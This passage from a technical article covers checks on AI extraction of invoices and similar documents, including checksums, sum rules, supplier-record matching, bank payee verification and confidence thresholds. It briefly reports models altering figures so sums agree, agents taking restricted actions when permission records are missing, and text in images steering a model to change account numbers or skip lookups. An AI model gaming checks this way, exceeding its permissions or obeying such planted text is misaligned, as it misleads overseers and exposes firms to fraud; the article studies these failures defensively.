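The test catches every error in a single digit. Such an error changes the long number by *d* × 10ᵏ, where *d* is between 1 and 9. Since 97 is a prime number that divides neither *d* nor any power of 10, the remainder changes. The test also catches two swapped neighbouring digits, for the same reason. If several digits are wrong, the number will pass by chance about one time in 97. A fraudster's account will always pass because it is a real account with correct check digits, so catching it requires comparing it with the supplier's details on file.

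### How much tolerance to allow

Sums on real invoices are sometimes off by a cent or two because of rounding. Hemmer and colleagues therefore accept a difference of up to 0.5% between the two sides of a rule. This allows a difference of €1.20 on the stationery invoice and €500 on an invoice for €100,000. If a model reads 100,000 as 100,400, the record still passes.

A percentage is a poor fit for rounding errors, which grow with the number of lines and not with the size of the bill. If the supplier rounds each of *n* lines to the nearest cent and then rounds the total, the sum can be off by at most

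0.005 × (*n* + 1)

which is 1.5 cents for two lines and about 10 cents for twenty. Some shops round more coarsely than this, but even then a fixed amount for each currency works better than a percentage. With a limit of 10 cents, the €400 error would fail the check.

### What the checks caught on real receipts

Hemmer and colleagues relabelled two public collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE, to fit their schema. They then tested two small models from 2024. Ministral 8B takes only text, while Pixtral 12B also takes images. Current models are far better, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but what the checks caught and missed is still useful to know.

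The form check removed only 0% to 0.9% of outputs, even though the models wrote without constrained decoding. The other two checks removed many more. When Pixtral was used without any training on receipts, 44% of its CORD records and 20% of its SROIE records passed all three checks. Of the records that passed, 4.5% of those from CORD and none of those from SROIE were completely correct.

The results were much better for a version of Ministral that the researchers had fine-tuned on correctly labelled receipts. Among its records that passed every check, 83.5% were completely correct on CORD and 25.3% on SROIE. The published percentages also make it possible to work out what happened to 100 typical receipts from each collection:

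| Per 100 receipts, fine-tuned Ministral | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct before any check | 74 | 17 |
| Passed every check | 85 | 46 |
| Passed and completely correct | 71 | 12 |
| Wrong records stopped | 12 of 26 | 48 of 83 |
| Correct records stopped | 3 of 74 | 5 of 17 |

The checks stopped about half of the wrong records in both collections, with a slightly higher share on SROIE. Final accuracy differs greatly mainly because the model was right far more often on CORD before the checks. CORD's receipts are easier because the collection's publishers blurred everything except the items and totals, while SROIE's have more complicated taxes and a lot of unrelated text.

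A record that passes the checks is therefore more likely to be right if it comes from a better model. If a model got 95% of records completely right, and the checks stopped the same shares of right and wrong records as on CORD, about 97% of the records that passed would be right. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

"Completely correct" is a strict standard, and many of the failures were small. Field by field, the records that passed had an F1 of 98.1 out of 100 on CORD and 90.6 on SROIE. Hemmer and colleagues say so many records obeyed every rule despite containing an error mainly because absent fields leave rules untested. A rule runs only if every field in it has a value, and the software calculates some missing values from the others. If a model extracts only the two line items from the stationery invoice and misreads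 80.00 as 30.00, the software calculates a net of 150.00 and has no other figure to check it against. The more fields a model fills in, the more likely it is to break a rule, so records with fewer fields are more likely to pass. Some fields, such as item names, have no rule.

A payment system can treat an untested rule as a failed one. For example, it might pay an invoice only if the model read the net, tax and gross from the page and the net and tax added up to the gross. More invoices would then need review, including some that legitimately show no tax.

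The rules also reject some correct records. After the researchers corrected the labels, 3.5% of CORD's receipts and 4.5% of SROIE's still broke a rule. The most common cause was number format, since "1.250" can mean 1.25 or 1,250. Some receipts had a structure that the schema couldn't express, such as a discount given only as a percentage, and others were cropped or faded. A few did have wrong sums.

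If 4% of invoices failed the checks despite being read correctly, the firm that handles 20,000 a month would have to review 800 such invoices, compared with the 100 on which its model gets the total wrong. It could avoid many of these false alarms by recording which number format each supplier uses. When the supplier's own sums are wrong, the firm should probably stop the payment anyway. How much the rules help also varies, and on another set of documents they added little useful information.

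### Retrying until the rules pass

Hemmer and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask the model again when a record fails. They had Pixtral write up to 16 versions of each record, with some randomness, and kept one that passed. On CORD, the share of receipts with a passing record rose from 44% to 83%, but the number of completely correct records among them rose only from about 2 to about 3 per 100 receipts. On SROIE, the share with a passing record rose from 20% to 51%, and still none was completely correct.

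With 16 attempts, a model has many chances to produce figures that happen to agree. The rules then select for consistency, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw some models alter prices to match the total even without retries. They also found that when a receipt has no total, models add up the items and sometimes get the sum wrong.

A source check is a partial defence, because an altered price usually doesn't appear on the page. It also seems wise to count the attempts each record took, and to send a record to a person if it passed only after several.

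### When the model is right and the OCR is wrong

A source check prevents the model from correcting OCR errors, although that ability is one reason to use a model that can see the page. Suppose the OCR reads the total as 210.00, but the model correctly reads 240.00 from the image. The check rejects the right answer because "240.00" isn't in the OCR text.

Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that OCR makes few errors on such documents and that ordinary OCR software still reads better than VLMs. They base the second point on a 2023 study of GPT-4V, which is too old to settle the matter. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the best VLM tied with the best traditional system in tests on Greek books.

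Their own results suggest that the source check can reject a considerable share of correct records. On SROIE, it rejected 39 of every 100 records from the fine-tuned model, including about 5 of the 17 that were completely correct. It rejected 29% of the correct records and 41% of the wrong ones, which makes it a weak filter on these receipts. The domain rules, applied to the remaining records, stopped about 14 wrong ones per 100 receipts and hardly any correct ones. OCR errors may not explain all of the wrong rejections, since a long item name can also fail if the OCR returns its words in the wrong order. On CORD, where the images are cleaner, the source check rejected nothing.

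The objection is a good reason not to discard every record that fails a source check, but the check is still useful for comparing the model's reading with the OCR's. When they differ, other evidence can sometimes show which is right. On the stationery invoice, the net and the tax add up to 240.00, which supports the model's reading. If the two disagree about a digit in the IBAN, the checksum will reject at least one reading. A payment system could accept the model's value when such evidence supports it. The sum is weaker evidence if the model is known to adjust figures to make them agree, and a second reading of just that part of the image would then help.

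For an invoice number or a date, there may be nothing on the page to settle the disagreement, so a person has to check it. This is less of a loss than it seems, because context rarely helps a model correct a digit. Răduță and colleagues' system tries to prevent the problem by grading each page's OCR quality and sending pages that score below 85% to a stronger vision model.

### Rules that need a model to apply them

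The stationery invoice needs only three sums, which a programmer can write once. Other documents need rules that depend on their layout or on exceptions. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Canadian bank BMO that checks mortgage applications, which include payslips, tax forms and bank statements. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, to test several dozen rules on about 1,000 documents, and sorted the rules into five categories. The table gives an example of each, with the share of results that didn't exactly match the experts' answers.

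| Category | Example | Full system (%) | Without external calculation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding content | Is the social insurance number on the tax form? | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional logic | If this period's insurance contribution is blank, is the yearly figure within the legal cap? | 3 | 3 |
| Several steps | Does "period 22 of 26" fit the start date and pay frequency? | 28 | 29 |
| Plain arithmetic | Does the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals equal the closing balance? | 5 | 10 |
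| Arithmetic with conditions | Does rate times hours, rounded to the cent, equal regular pay? Skip if either is missing. | 7 | 56 |

For the arithmetic rules, the model writes a formula, such as 100 + 200 + 300, and a conventional program calculates the result. A second model call then checks that the formula fits the rule and can send it back for correction up to twice. When the researchers removed this step and left the calculation to the model, errors on arithmetic with conditions rose from 7% to 56%. Newer models calculate better, but there is little reason to use one for a sum that a program can do exactly.

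The layout of the page mattered just as much. The full system converts each page into text with markup that preserves its tables and groups. When the model received only the page images, it got about two-thirds of the results wrong in three of the five categories. The whole process adds less than one US cent per rule, which is cheap compared with a clerk's time but far more expensive than ordinary arithmetic.

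These percentages measure how often the check goes wrong, so the model that applies a rule is another source of error. One payslip in the paper lists deductions of 1427.28, 4683.88, 344.28, 660.50 and 617.50, which add up to 7733.44, but gives the total as 7633.44. The check should report a mismatch. In one kind of failure the researchers describe, the model changes 660.50 to 560.50 in its formula, so the sum comes to 7633.44 and the check reports no mismatch. The external calculator can't prevent this, because it correctly adds the numbers it receives. A source check on the numbers in the formula would find that 560.50 isn't on the payslip.

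In another example, the payslip has no start date for the pay period, and the model enters the payment date instead. A source check would accept that date because it appears on the page, just as it accepts the print date on the stationery invoice.

Models can also report false errors by applying a rule to the wrong figures. In the paper's example, a payslip's earnings table lists amounts of 1625.00, 32.50 and 5.94, a subtotal of 1663.44, and a deduction of 38.44. The correct gross pay is 1625.00. The model adds the subtotal to the three amounts it already includes, adds the deduction instead of subtracting it, and gets 3365.32, so it reports an error on a correct payslip.

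## Checking against records outside the input

A well-made forged invoice can pass every check that uses only the invoice itself. To check whether the firm owes the money, a payment system has to compare the invoice with a record the sender didn't write, such as the firm's own purchase order.

### Why the page is not enough

The argument for outside records has three premises:

1. A check that reads only the input can't show that the input is false, unless the input contradicts itself or something generally known.
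2. A model's own knowledge can't make up for this, because it may be out of date or wrong.
3. Some actions are right only if a particular fact about the world is true.

The conclusion is that those actions need a record that the sender of the input doesn't control.

The first premise holds however carefully the system reads, because a second OCR engine, a larger model and a box around the total all rely on the same page. The model's memory doesn't help either, because an address in it may be out of date and the supplier's account number is probably not in it at all. The third premise limits the conclusion to certain tasks. Paying for 50 chairs requires an outside record because the payment is right only if the chairs arrived. Transcribing an old letter for an archive requires only a faithful reading, so checking an outside record would add work for little benefit.

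An outside record can also be wrong, since someone had to enter it, but it still helps because its errors are mostly unrelated to the model's errors in reading the page. If a model misreads one price in 200 and one purchase order in 100 has the wrong price, both will be wrong for only about one invoice in 20,000, and even then the two wrong prices will rarely match.

This protection disappears if the sender can influence the record. If a clerk changes a supplier's stored bank account in response to an emailed request, a forged invoice with the new account will match the record. A source therefore counts as validated only if someone confirmed its entries independently of the sender, the sender can't change them, and they are recent enough for the decision.

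### Finding the right record

A record check has four steps. Software converts the extracted name into an identifier, such as a supplier number, and fetches the record stored under it. It then compares the extracted data with that record field by field and applies a rule to anything that is missing or only nearly matches. If the first step produces the wrong supplier number, the software compares the invoice with another company's record.

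If the invoice includes a tax or company registration number, an exact search for that number is the safest way to find the supplier. Searching by name is harder, because companies abbreviate their names and often have subsidiaries with similar ones. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025), which used data on Portuguese companies, reports false positive rates of 20% to 40% for some matching methods.

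Language models can match names too, but Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that the models become less strict as a company's file grows. The researchers used records of suppliers to French public bodies, with registration numbers, hidden from the models, that showed which records belonged together. For each of 266 companies, a model saw one to sixteen verified records and had to say whether a new record belonged to the same company.

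Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5% of similarly named companies as matches with one record on file, and 36.8% with sixteen. The share of true matches it recognised also rose, from 18% to 88%, but its ability to tell true matches from false ones improved only modestly. Most of the change came from a greater tendency to accept matches, whether true or false. The false match rate rose by between 13.5 and 32.3 percentage points across six open models, by 24 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and by 22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5.

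One wrong match also makes the next more likely. When one of four records on file belonged to a different company, Qwen3-32B accepted another record from that company 65% of the time, compared with 33% when the file had no wrong records. The researchers deliberately chose confusing names, so error rates on an ordinary supplier list should be lower. The effect didn't appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address was enough to identify a company. For payments, it still seems safer to let a model suggest suppliers but require an exact match on a number before sending money.

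How to treat a missing field depends on whether a false match or a missed one is worse. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports an F1 of 95 out of 100 for GPT-5 Nano with a prompt that treats missing data as normal and declares a match unless two records contradict each other. This rule makes sense when the main danger is overlooking someone on a sanctions list. It would be dangerous in a payment system, where an invoice with a familiar name and few other details would match because nothing contradicted it.

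AI agents don't always stop when the record they need is missing. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), agents worked in simulated companies and had to look up whether a request was allowed. On 27 tasks, six models took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed it was forbidden, and in 10.3% of runs when the researchers removed the deciding record.

Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken without the record, and outside those tasks the gap was small enough to be due to chance. In the worst case, permission depended on a cumulative cross-border total, and the models went ahead in 72% of runs without that total. A rule in ordinary software avoids this problem by blocking the action whenever the lookup returns nothing.

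### Matching an invoice to an order and a delivery

Accounts offices have long compared invoices with two other documents, in a procedure called three-way matching. In the example from Paylocity's *The Importance of Three-Way Matching in Accounts Payable*, a firm orders 50 office chairs at $100 each. When they arrive, staff check the number and condition of the chairs and write a receipt. The accounts team then compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the receipt. One way to write the rule for each line of the invoice is:

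quantity billed ≤ quantity received − quantity already billed
price billed ≤ price ordered

An invoice for 50 chairs fails if only 47 arrive, even though it matches the order. Subtracting what the supplier has already billed stops the firm from paying the same invoice twice. Accounting software can do this comparison line by line and list the exceptions. Sage Intacct's *2026 R2 intelligent 3 way matching automation* gives the example of an item that the firm ordered at $5 and the supplier billed at $8.

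An AI agent with access to all these records may not compare them. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which agents run an online business for a year, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each from a dishonest supplier, but only 103 arrived. No message showed the two quantities together, and the agent never compared its warehouse stock with its orders, so it lost ¥5,264 on the 47 missing packs. It sent 17 orders to dishonest suppliers during the year.

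Comparing only the amounts can miss a missing approval. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a $45,000 invoice matches its purchase order exactly, but the procurement department hasn't approved the order. Current policy requires a procurement review above $25,000. The agent's written instructions are out of date and don't include this check, so the agent concludes that everything is in order.

Rules and limits become outdated, just as addresses do. In one of Zhao and Lin's tasks, a supervisor with a standing limit of 100,000 makes a payment of 86,400. A later notice lowers the limit to 50,000, so the right decision depends on whether the notice has taken effect. A system that stores only the latest limit would get some of these cases wrong, so each entry needs a start date, and the lookup has to search for later changes.

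Invoices for services are harder to match to records because there is no delivery to count. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with lawyers at deciding whether to approve legal invoices under billing rules. The best model was right 92% of the time, and experienced lawyers at most 72%. The researchers work for Onit, a legal software company, so they have an interest in the result. Even a model with a perfect score could establish only that an invoice followed the rules, not that a lawyer worked the hours billed.

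### Checking the supplier's bank account

The account number on an invoice should exactly match the one in the firm's supplier file. If it doesn't, the payment should stop until someone confirms the change with the supplier, using a phone number the firm already had. A phone number on the invoice isn't reliable for this check, because a forger may answer it.

A payer has no stored account details for a new supplier, but the supplier's bank has a record of who owns the account. Since October 2025, banks across the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account holder's before a transfer, through a service called Verification of Payee. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, the payer's bank sends a request to the payee's bank, which replies with "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible".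 The payer then decides whether to continue, and if they do, the money goes to the account number they gave, even if the name doesn't match.

The check addresses a common kind of forgery. As Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* explains, the fraudster keeps the name of a payee the victim knows but substitutes another account number. The check can't stop a fraudster who has opened an account for a real company whose name they chose. For a first invoice, the firm also needs a purchase order or an employee who can confirm that they asked for the goods.

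Many honest payments don't match exactly. ABBL's *Verification of Payee* (2025) reports early results from Luxembourg of 60% match, 19% close match, 14% no match and 7% verification not possible. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) defines a close match as a minor difference, for example in punctuation, word order or the company's legal form.

An automated system needs a rule for every result a check can return. According to Convera's *Verification of Payee*, the payment company lets payments in uploaded files proceed automatically after a match, a close match or "verification not possible". If the Luxembourg shares applied to a firm with 20,000 payments a month, about 1,400 would go out unverified and another 2,800 would return "no match". The real numbers would probably be much lower, because a firm pays the same suppliers repeatedly and has to correct each name only once. That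 would make it practical to hold unverified payments to new accounts while letting payments to established ones through.

### Matching a medicine to a prescription

Hospitals use a similar procedure when nurses give medicines. The nurse scans barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and software alerts the nurse if the scan doesn't match the order. This is meant to ensure the right patient, drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and time. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors in the first four but has little effect on timing errors. Results varied considerably between hospitals, perhaps because of how staff used the system.

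A VLM that reads the label could replace the barcode scan, but it would still need the patient's prescription for comparison. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) tested a phone app that reads prescriptions and accepts a drug name only if it appears in the page's OCR text. On 49 photographs of invented prescriptions, this rule and several others cut unsafe outputs from 45 to 1 without removing any correct medicine. But the app has no list of drugs, so if the OCR misreads a drug's name as another plausible word, the wrong name can pass. A pharmacy's copy of the prescription would expose that error unless the wrong drug was also on it.

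Spoken orders often lack the details needed to check them against records. In a study of trauma teams, *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, only 14.1% of 163 medication orders were complete. The dose was missing from 38% and the drug's name from 26%, as in "Give another 50 mcg". Most people in the room probably understood that order, and a model could guess the drug from the conversation. But if the model fills in its guess, the software will check the guess instead of the order. The system should ask for the missing detail, or at least mark it as inferred. In an emergency, there may be no written prescription yet, so the best available check is to read the order back to the doctor.

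Barcode checks can also use the wrong record. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* warns that a patient may get the wrong treatment if staff wrongly assume that a wristband is correct. The software will then correctly match the medicine to someone else's prescription. The study also found that some staff scanned items after using them, which is too late for an alert to help.

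### Giving the model a record, or using it as a veto

A system can retrieve a record and show it to the model to improve its answer. Alternatively, the model can answer without seeing the record, and ordinary software can then compare the answer with the record and block the action if they differ.

A dictionary of drug names is an example of the first use. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* tested this on 3,474 spoken passages that mentioned a drug. The speech recogniser got 32% of characters wrong. Having Claude Sonnet 4 correct the transcript lowered this to 16%, and looking up terms in a dictionary before the correction lowered it to 8%. But a dictionary can't show whether a patient should receive the drug. Correcting a transcript with one might even turn a garbled word, which a nurse would question, into the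 name of a real but wrong medicine.

A record used to check a field shouldn't also be given to the model as input for reading that field. If a model sees the purchase order while it reads the invoice, it may copy the price from the order. Some models favoured text over images in this way in tests of conflicting inputs. The check will then pass even if the invoice shows a different price, because both prices being compared came from the order. To avoid this, the system can fetch the order only after the model has read the invoice.

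Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, studied retrieval for finding hazards in photographs of building sites, a task in which the model has to judge the whole scene. For each photograph, their system finds the five most similar images in a library of 1,040 and gives the model their descriptions, which list the hazards experts identified. It also provides a list of conditions for each type of hazard. The model may report a hazard only if it can see at least one sign of unsafe behaviour, one unsafe physical condition and one failure of organisation, such as a missing safety barrier.

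The researchers tested nine setups on 260 other photographs, mainly with GPT-4V, an old model. These are seven of them:

| Setup | Reported hazards with no visible support (%) | Real hazards found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General question only | 55.0 | 65.8 |
| General question, then a second pass to delete unsupported claims | 18.5 | 70.6 |
| Safety regulations retrieved | 24.1 | 74.6 |
| Similar images retrieved | 4.3 | 89.8 |
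| List of conditions | 8.1 | 86.1 |
| Similar images and list of conditions | 1.0 | 89.9 |
| The same, followed by regulations and a written report | 6.1 | 89.6 |

Similar images helped far more than regulations, probably because regulations define violations without describing how they look in a photograph. The complete system also improved newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose unsupported claims fell from 45% to 4.8%.

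The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers made sure that no scene appeared in both the test set and the library, but the photographs in both came from the same three collections, so the system may do worse on an unfamiliar site. It is also hard to explain why the share of real hazards found rose by about five points when the second pass could only delete claims.

For 43 of the 421 hazards in the test, retrieval failed because none of the five images showed the same type of hazard. When this happened, 26% of the claims were unsupported, compared with 3.8% when retrieval succeeded. Electrocution made up 12% of the hazards in the test but less than 1% of those in the library. Like an accounts office dealing with a new supplier, the system may have no matching record for a rare hazard, but it still gives an answer. It would be safer to flag photographs that have no close match in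 the library.

The retrieved descriptions also led the model to report things that were sometimes in a description but not in the photograph. These errors made up a third of the remaining false reports, and about half when the system retrieved 20 images instead of five. Of the regulations retrieved, 8.6% were irrelevant. The model also reintroduced some unsupported hazards when it wrote the final report, which raised their rate from 1.0% to 6.1%. Ordinary software could remove any hazard that the model hadn't confirmed before writing the report.

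The list of conditions works like a veto, but GPT-4V itself checks the photograph against it, so the veto depends on the same reading of the photograph as the report does. Pictures of other sites also can't establish a fact about this one. If an action depends on whether an inspector approved a scaffold, the system needs the site's inspection record.

### Forged documents and text that steers the model

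An attacker can deliberately falsify an input, for instance by adding text to an image to steer a model towards a different amount or account number. Less visible changes can also work. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) found that altering an invoice image could make two document-reading models, Donut and Pix2Struct, give an answer the attacker had chosen. Both models are much older than today's leading ones.

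Other forgeries are meant to deceive both people and models. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) warns that image generators could produce realistic invoices and payment screenshots for fraud. However, the official warnings about invoice fraud that it reviews don't link known cases to a particular image model.

Inspecting a document more closely may do little to reveal a forgery. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents create 134 forgeries from 47 real financial documents by changing names, addresses and identifying numbers. Three people experienced in reviewing loan documents made 132 judgements without knowing that the files were forged. Only 14 of those judgements raised a concern caused by the edits.

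All 14 concerns involved identifiers that disagreed, such as two different account numbers in one statement. The reviewers found nothing in the 31 files with no such disagreement. None of their complaints about a document's appearance pointed to a real edit. The study is small, it included no genuine files for comparison, and the company behind it, Scam.ai, sells fraud detection. But it is consistent with the argument for checking outside records, because a lender can find little on the page when a forger keeps the numbers consistent. The bank that supposedly issued the statement could still say whether the account exists and who owns it.

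A record check doesn't need to recognise a forgery or a steering attempt in order to stop its effect:

| Deception | What the record check finds |
|---|---|
| Text in an image makes the model return another account number | The number differs from the stored account |
| A forged invoice from a known supplier gives a new account | The number differs from the stored account |
| An invoice bills for goods that nobody ordered | There is no purchase order |
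| A forged bank statement supports a loan application | Nothing, unless the lender asks the bank |
| Text in an image changes a field that no record covers, such as an expense category | Nothing |
| An employee creates a false order and a false delivery receipt | Nothing |

Steering text can defeat the check if the model controls the check. A model that decides whether to look up the supplier might follow an instruction to skip the lookup, and one that can edit the supplier file might store the fraudster's account there before the comparison runs. Ordinary software should therefore run the lookup and the comparison every time, and the model that reads invoices should have no permission to change the records used to check them.

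## Confidence scores and the threshold for acting without review

If a model mistakes the print date for the invoice date, the record can pass every form check, source check and domain rule, and the purchase order won't contradict it. For errors like this, a payment system needs an estimate of how likely the record is to be right, and a threshold above which it pays without human review.

### When to skip the review

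Suppose a review costs *c*, a wrong action costs *L*, and a record is right with probability *p*. If the software acts without a review, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If a person reviews the record first and always catches an error, the cost is *c*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, which means

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If a review costs €2 and a wrong payment costs €500, *p*, the probability that the record is correct, has to exceed 0.996 to justify paying without review. At a probability of 0.99, skipping the review saves €2 but leads to an average loss of €5.

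*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces this cost-based approach to a 1970 paper by Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability, only which side of the threshold it falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, a *p* of 0.88 leads to the same decision as a *p* of 0.96. This is less helpful for a payment system, which has to distinguish 0.99 from 0.997.

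The threshold depends heavily on the loss. If a wrong date in a draft costs €5 to fix, the software can act at any probability above 0.6. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, the threshold is 0.96 for a €50 invoice and 0.99996 for a €50,000 one. No score described below comes close to supporting a threshold of 0.99996, so very large payments should go to a person whatever their score. Reviewers also miss some errors, which makes a review worth slightly less. If they miss a share *m* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/((1 − *m*) × *L*), or 0.995 in the €500 example when *m* is 20%.

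Much of the research instead limits selective risk, the error rate among the outputs that a system accepts without review. This is an average, so very safe records can offset risky ones. Suppose a system accepts 900 records with a 99.9% chance of being right and 100 with a 97% chance. It can expect 3.9 errors in 1,000, which is within a limit of 0.4%. But each of the 100 weaker records has an expected loss of €15, so the firm would do better to pay €2 to review each one.

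### Calibration and ranking

A threshold for acting without review works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the outputs scored 0.9 are right. Calibration isn't enough, because if 73% of a model's outputs are right and every output gets a score of 0.73, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which outputs to review.

The usual measure of how well a confidence score separates right values from wrong ones is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

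A confidence score can rank values well and still be badly calibrated. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, built a score for values that GPT-4o had extracted from business invoices. Its AUROC was 0.928, but it differed from the observed share of correct values by 0.199 on average. Kumar then used labelled examples to fit a curve that converts each score into the observed frequency of correct values. This cut the average gap to 0.034 and left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.926. Poor calibration is therefore fairly easy to repair with enough labelled data, but poor ranking is harder to repair because such a curve can't separate correct and incorrect values that have the same score.

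AUROC gives all pairs equal weight, whereas a threshold of 0.996 depends on the few highest-scoring values. A handful of wrong values near the top hardly changes AUROC but can make the threshold useless. It also helps to measure how many values a system can accept at a given error rate.

### Scores from the model itself

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Jin and colleagues had two vision-language models give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every value they extracted. The scores distinguished correct values from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the model and the documents. The models often gave high scores to wrong values.

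Another option is to use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens as it wrote. In Kumar's test, the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.705, about the same as the model's stated confidence at 0.692. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write each token next, so if it has chosen the wrong date and that date is clearly printed, it can copy every digit with a probability near 1.

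A third option, known as self-consistency, is to run the model several times with some randomness and measure how often the answers agree. This works for errors that vary from run to run. Suppose a digit is blurred and the model reads it as a 1 in 60% of runs and as a 7 in 40%. Five runs will all agree only 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 9% of the time, so disagreement will usually reveal the problem. But the systematic errors that Jin and colleagues found recur on every run, so they get the highest possible agreement score.

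Self-consistency over five readings had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73 in their tests, and it did worse than stated confidence in four of six settings. In Kumar's test, its AUROC was 0.744, slightly better than the alternatives. Kumar also notes that five readings give only six possible scores. If 95% of the values on which all five readings agree are correct, no threshold on this score can select a group that is 99.6% correct.

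### A score built from other evidence

Jin and colleagues combined the model's stated confidence with 33 other signals, in three groups:

- Perception signals show whether the value was easy to read. They include the sharpness, contrast and height of the print, the difference between the model's reading and the OCR text, and the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O.
- Layout signals show whether the value is where that field usually appears. The system finds past pages with text in similar places and compares the value's position, relative to the nearest label, with the field's position on those pages.
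- Validation signals show whether the value has the right format, passes any checksum or sum that applies, and matches the value that a second VLM extracted.

A conventional machine-learning model, trained on labelled extractions, combines these signals into one probability for each value. When the two VLMs disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability.

The researchers tested this with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on three public collections. Where a cell below has two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second for Gemini. The "combined score" rows use both models together.

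| | DocILE | FATURA | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test documents | 500 real invoices | 200 synthetic invoices | 200 advertising order forms |
| Values correct (%) | 52 / 54 | 60 / 64 | 63 / 64 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| AUROC, combined score | 0.915 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Accepted at 10% error, stated confidence (%) | 1.6 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 2.9 / 0.1 |
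| Accepted at 10% error, combined score (%) | 49 | 72 | 71 |
| Accepted at 5% error, combined score (%) | 28 | 68 | 41 |

The gain over stated confidence is very large, and on FATURA it is close to the most any score could achieve. About 60% of Qwen's values there were right, so even a perfect score could accept only about 67% of them at a 10% error rate (0.602 / 0.9). The combined signals accepted 66% for Qwen alone. Only more accurate readings could raise that share much further, and adding Gemini's values brought it to 72%. FATURA's invoices come from clean templates, so the results on the other two collections are a better guide to ordinary office work.

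On the real invoices, the system found 85% of Qwen's values on the page, but only 52% were correct, so at least a third of all the values were on the page and still counted as wrong. Some had the wrong role. For example, on one document Gemini gave the company that was paying as the customer billed, with a stated confidence of 0.988. Others were wrong only because names and addresses had to match the reference answer exactly, apart from case, accents and punctuation. A vendor name with a radio station's call sign added counted as an error.

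The domain rules added little to the score. Jin and colleagues explain that the documents had no identifiers with checksums and that the wrong values were well formed. A wrong company name, for example, is still a valid name. Only five of the 19 field types on the real invoices were amounts, so arithmetic couldn't test most of them. The rules should help more with payments, where the account number has check digits and the total is one of the fields that matter most.

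Layout had the most influence on the score, at 49% of the total, followed by perception at 39%. Layout can catch the print-date error. On a broadcaster's confirmation form, Gemini returned the date printed in the footer, with a stated confidence of 0.995. The combined score for that date was 0.083, because an issue date rarely appears in the footer. Qwen returned the correct date, which scored 0.943. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Layout signals are weakest on a new supplier's first invoice, when there are no similar pages to compare it with.

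A second system gives broadly similar results. Kumar had GPT-4o read each document twice, once to fill in each field and once to list the most prominent values on the page. Combining the two readings with OCR and image signals gave an AUROC of 0.928. A trained model that used only OCR signals and the type of field reached 0.896. One that used several statistics of the token probabilities, not just their average, reached 0.880, so these probabilities contain more information than their average alone. The test had only 267 fields, too few to draw conclusions from the smaller differences.

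Kumar also reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the 80% of fields with the highest scores. That can't be right if 26.6% of all fields were wrong, as the paper states. Even if the rejected 20% were all errors, the remaining errors would make up 6.6% of all fields, or about 8% of the accepted ones. The 99.1% figure may apply to a smaller group of top-scoring fields.

None of these results comes near the 0.996 threshold. At a 10% error rate and a €500 loss per error, each accepted value would cost €50 on average, to save a €2 review. A 10% error rate breaks even only if an error costs ten times as much as a review. But the error rate among accepted values also depends on how accurately the model reads. In the earlier example of a firm with 20,000 invoices a month, the model misreads 0.5% of totals, or 100 a month. If a score sends 2,000 invoices to review and catches half of those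 errors, the other 18,000 have an error rate of 0.28%. Their average expected loss is €1.39 per invoice, less than the €2 cost of a review.

### What a second model adds

A different model may not repeat the first model's mistake. How much this helps depends on how often the two fail on the same cases. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, and 10% if they always fail on the same cases. In between, if both checks miss a share *m* and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, they both miss

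*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

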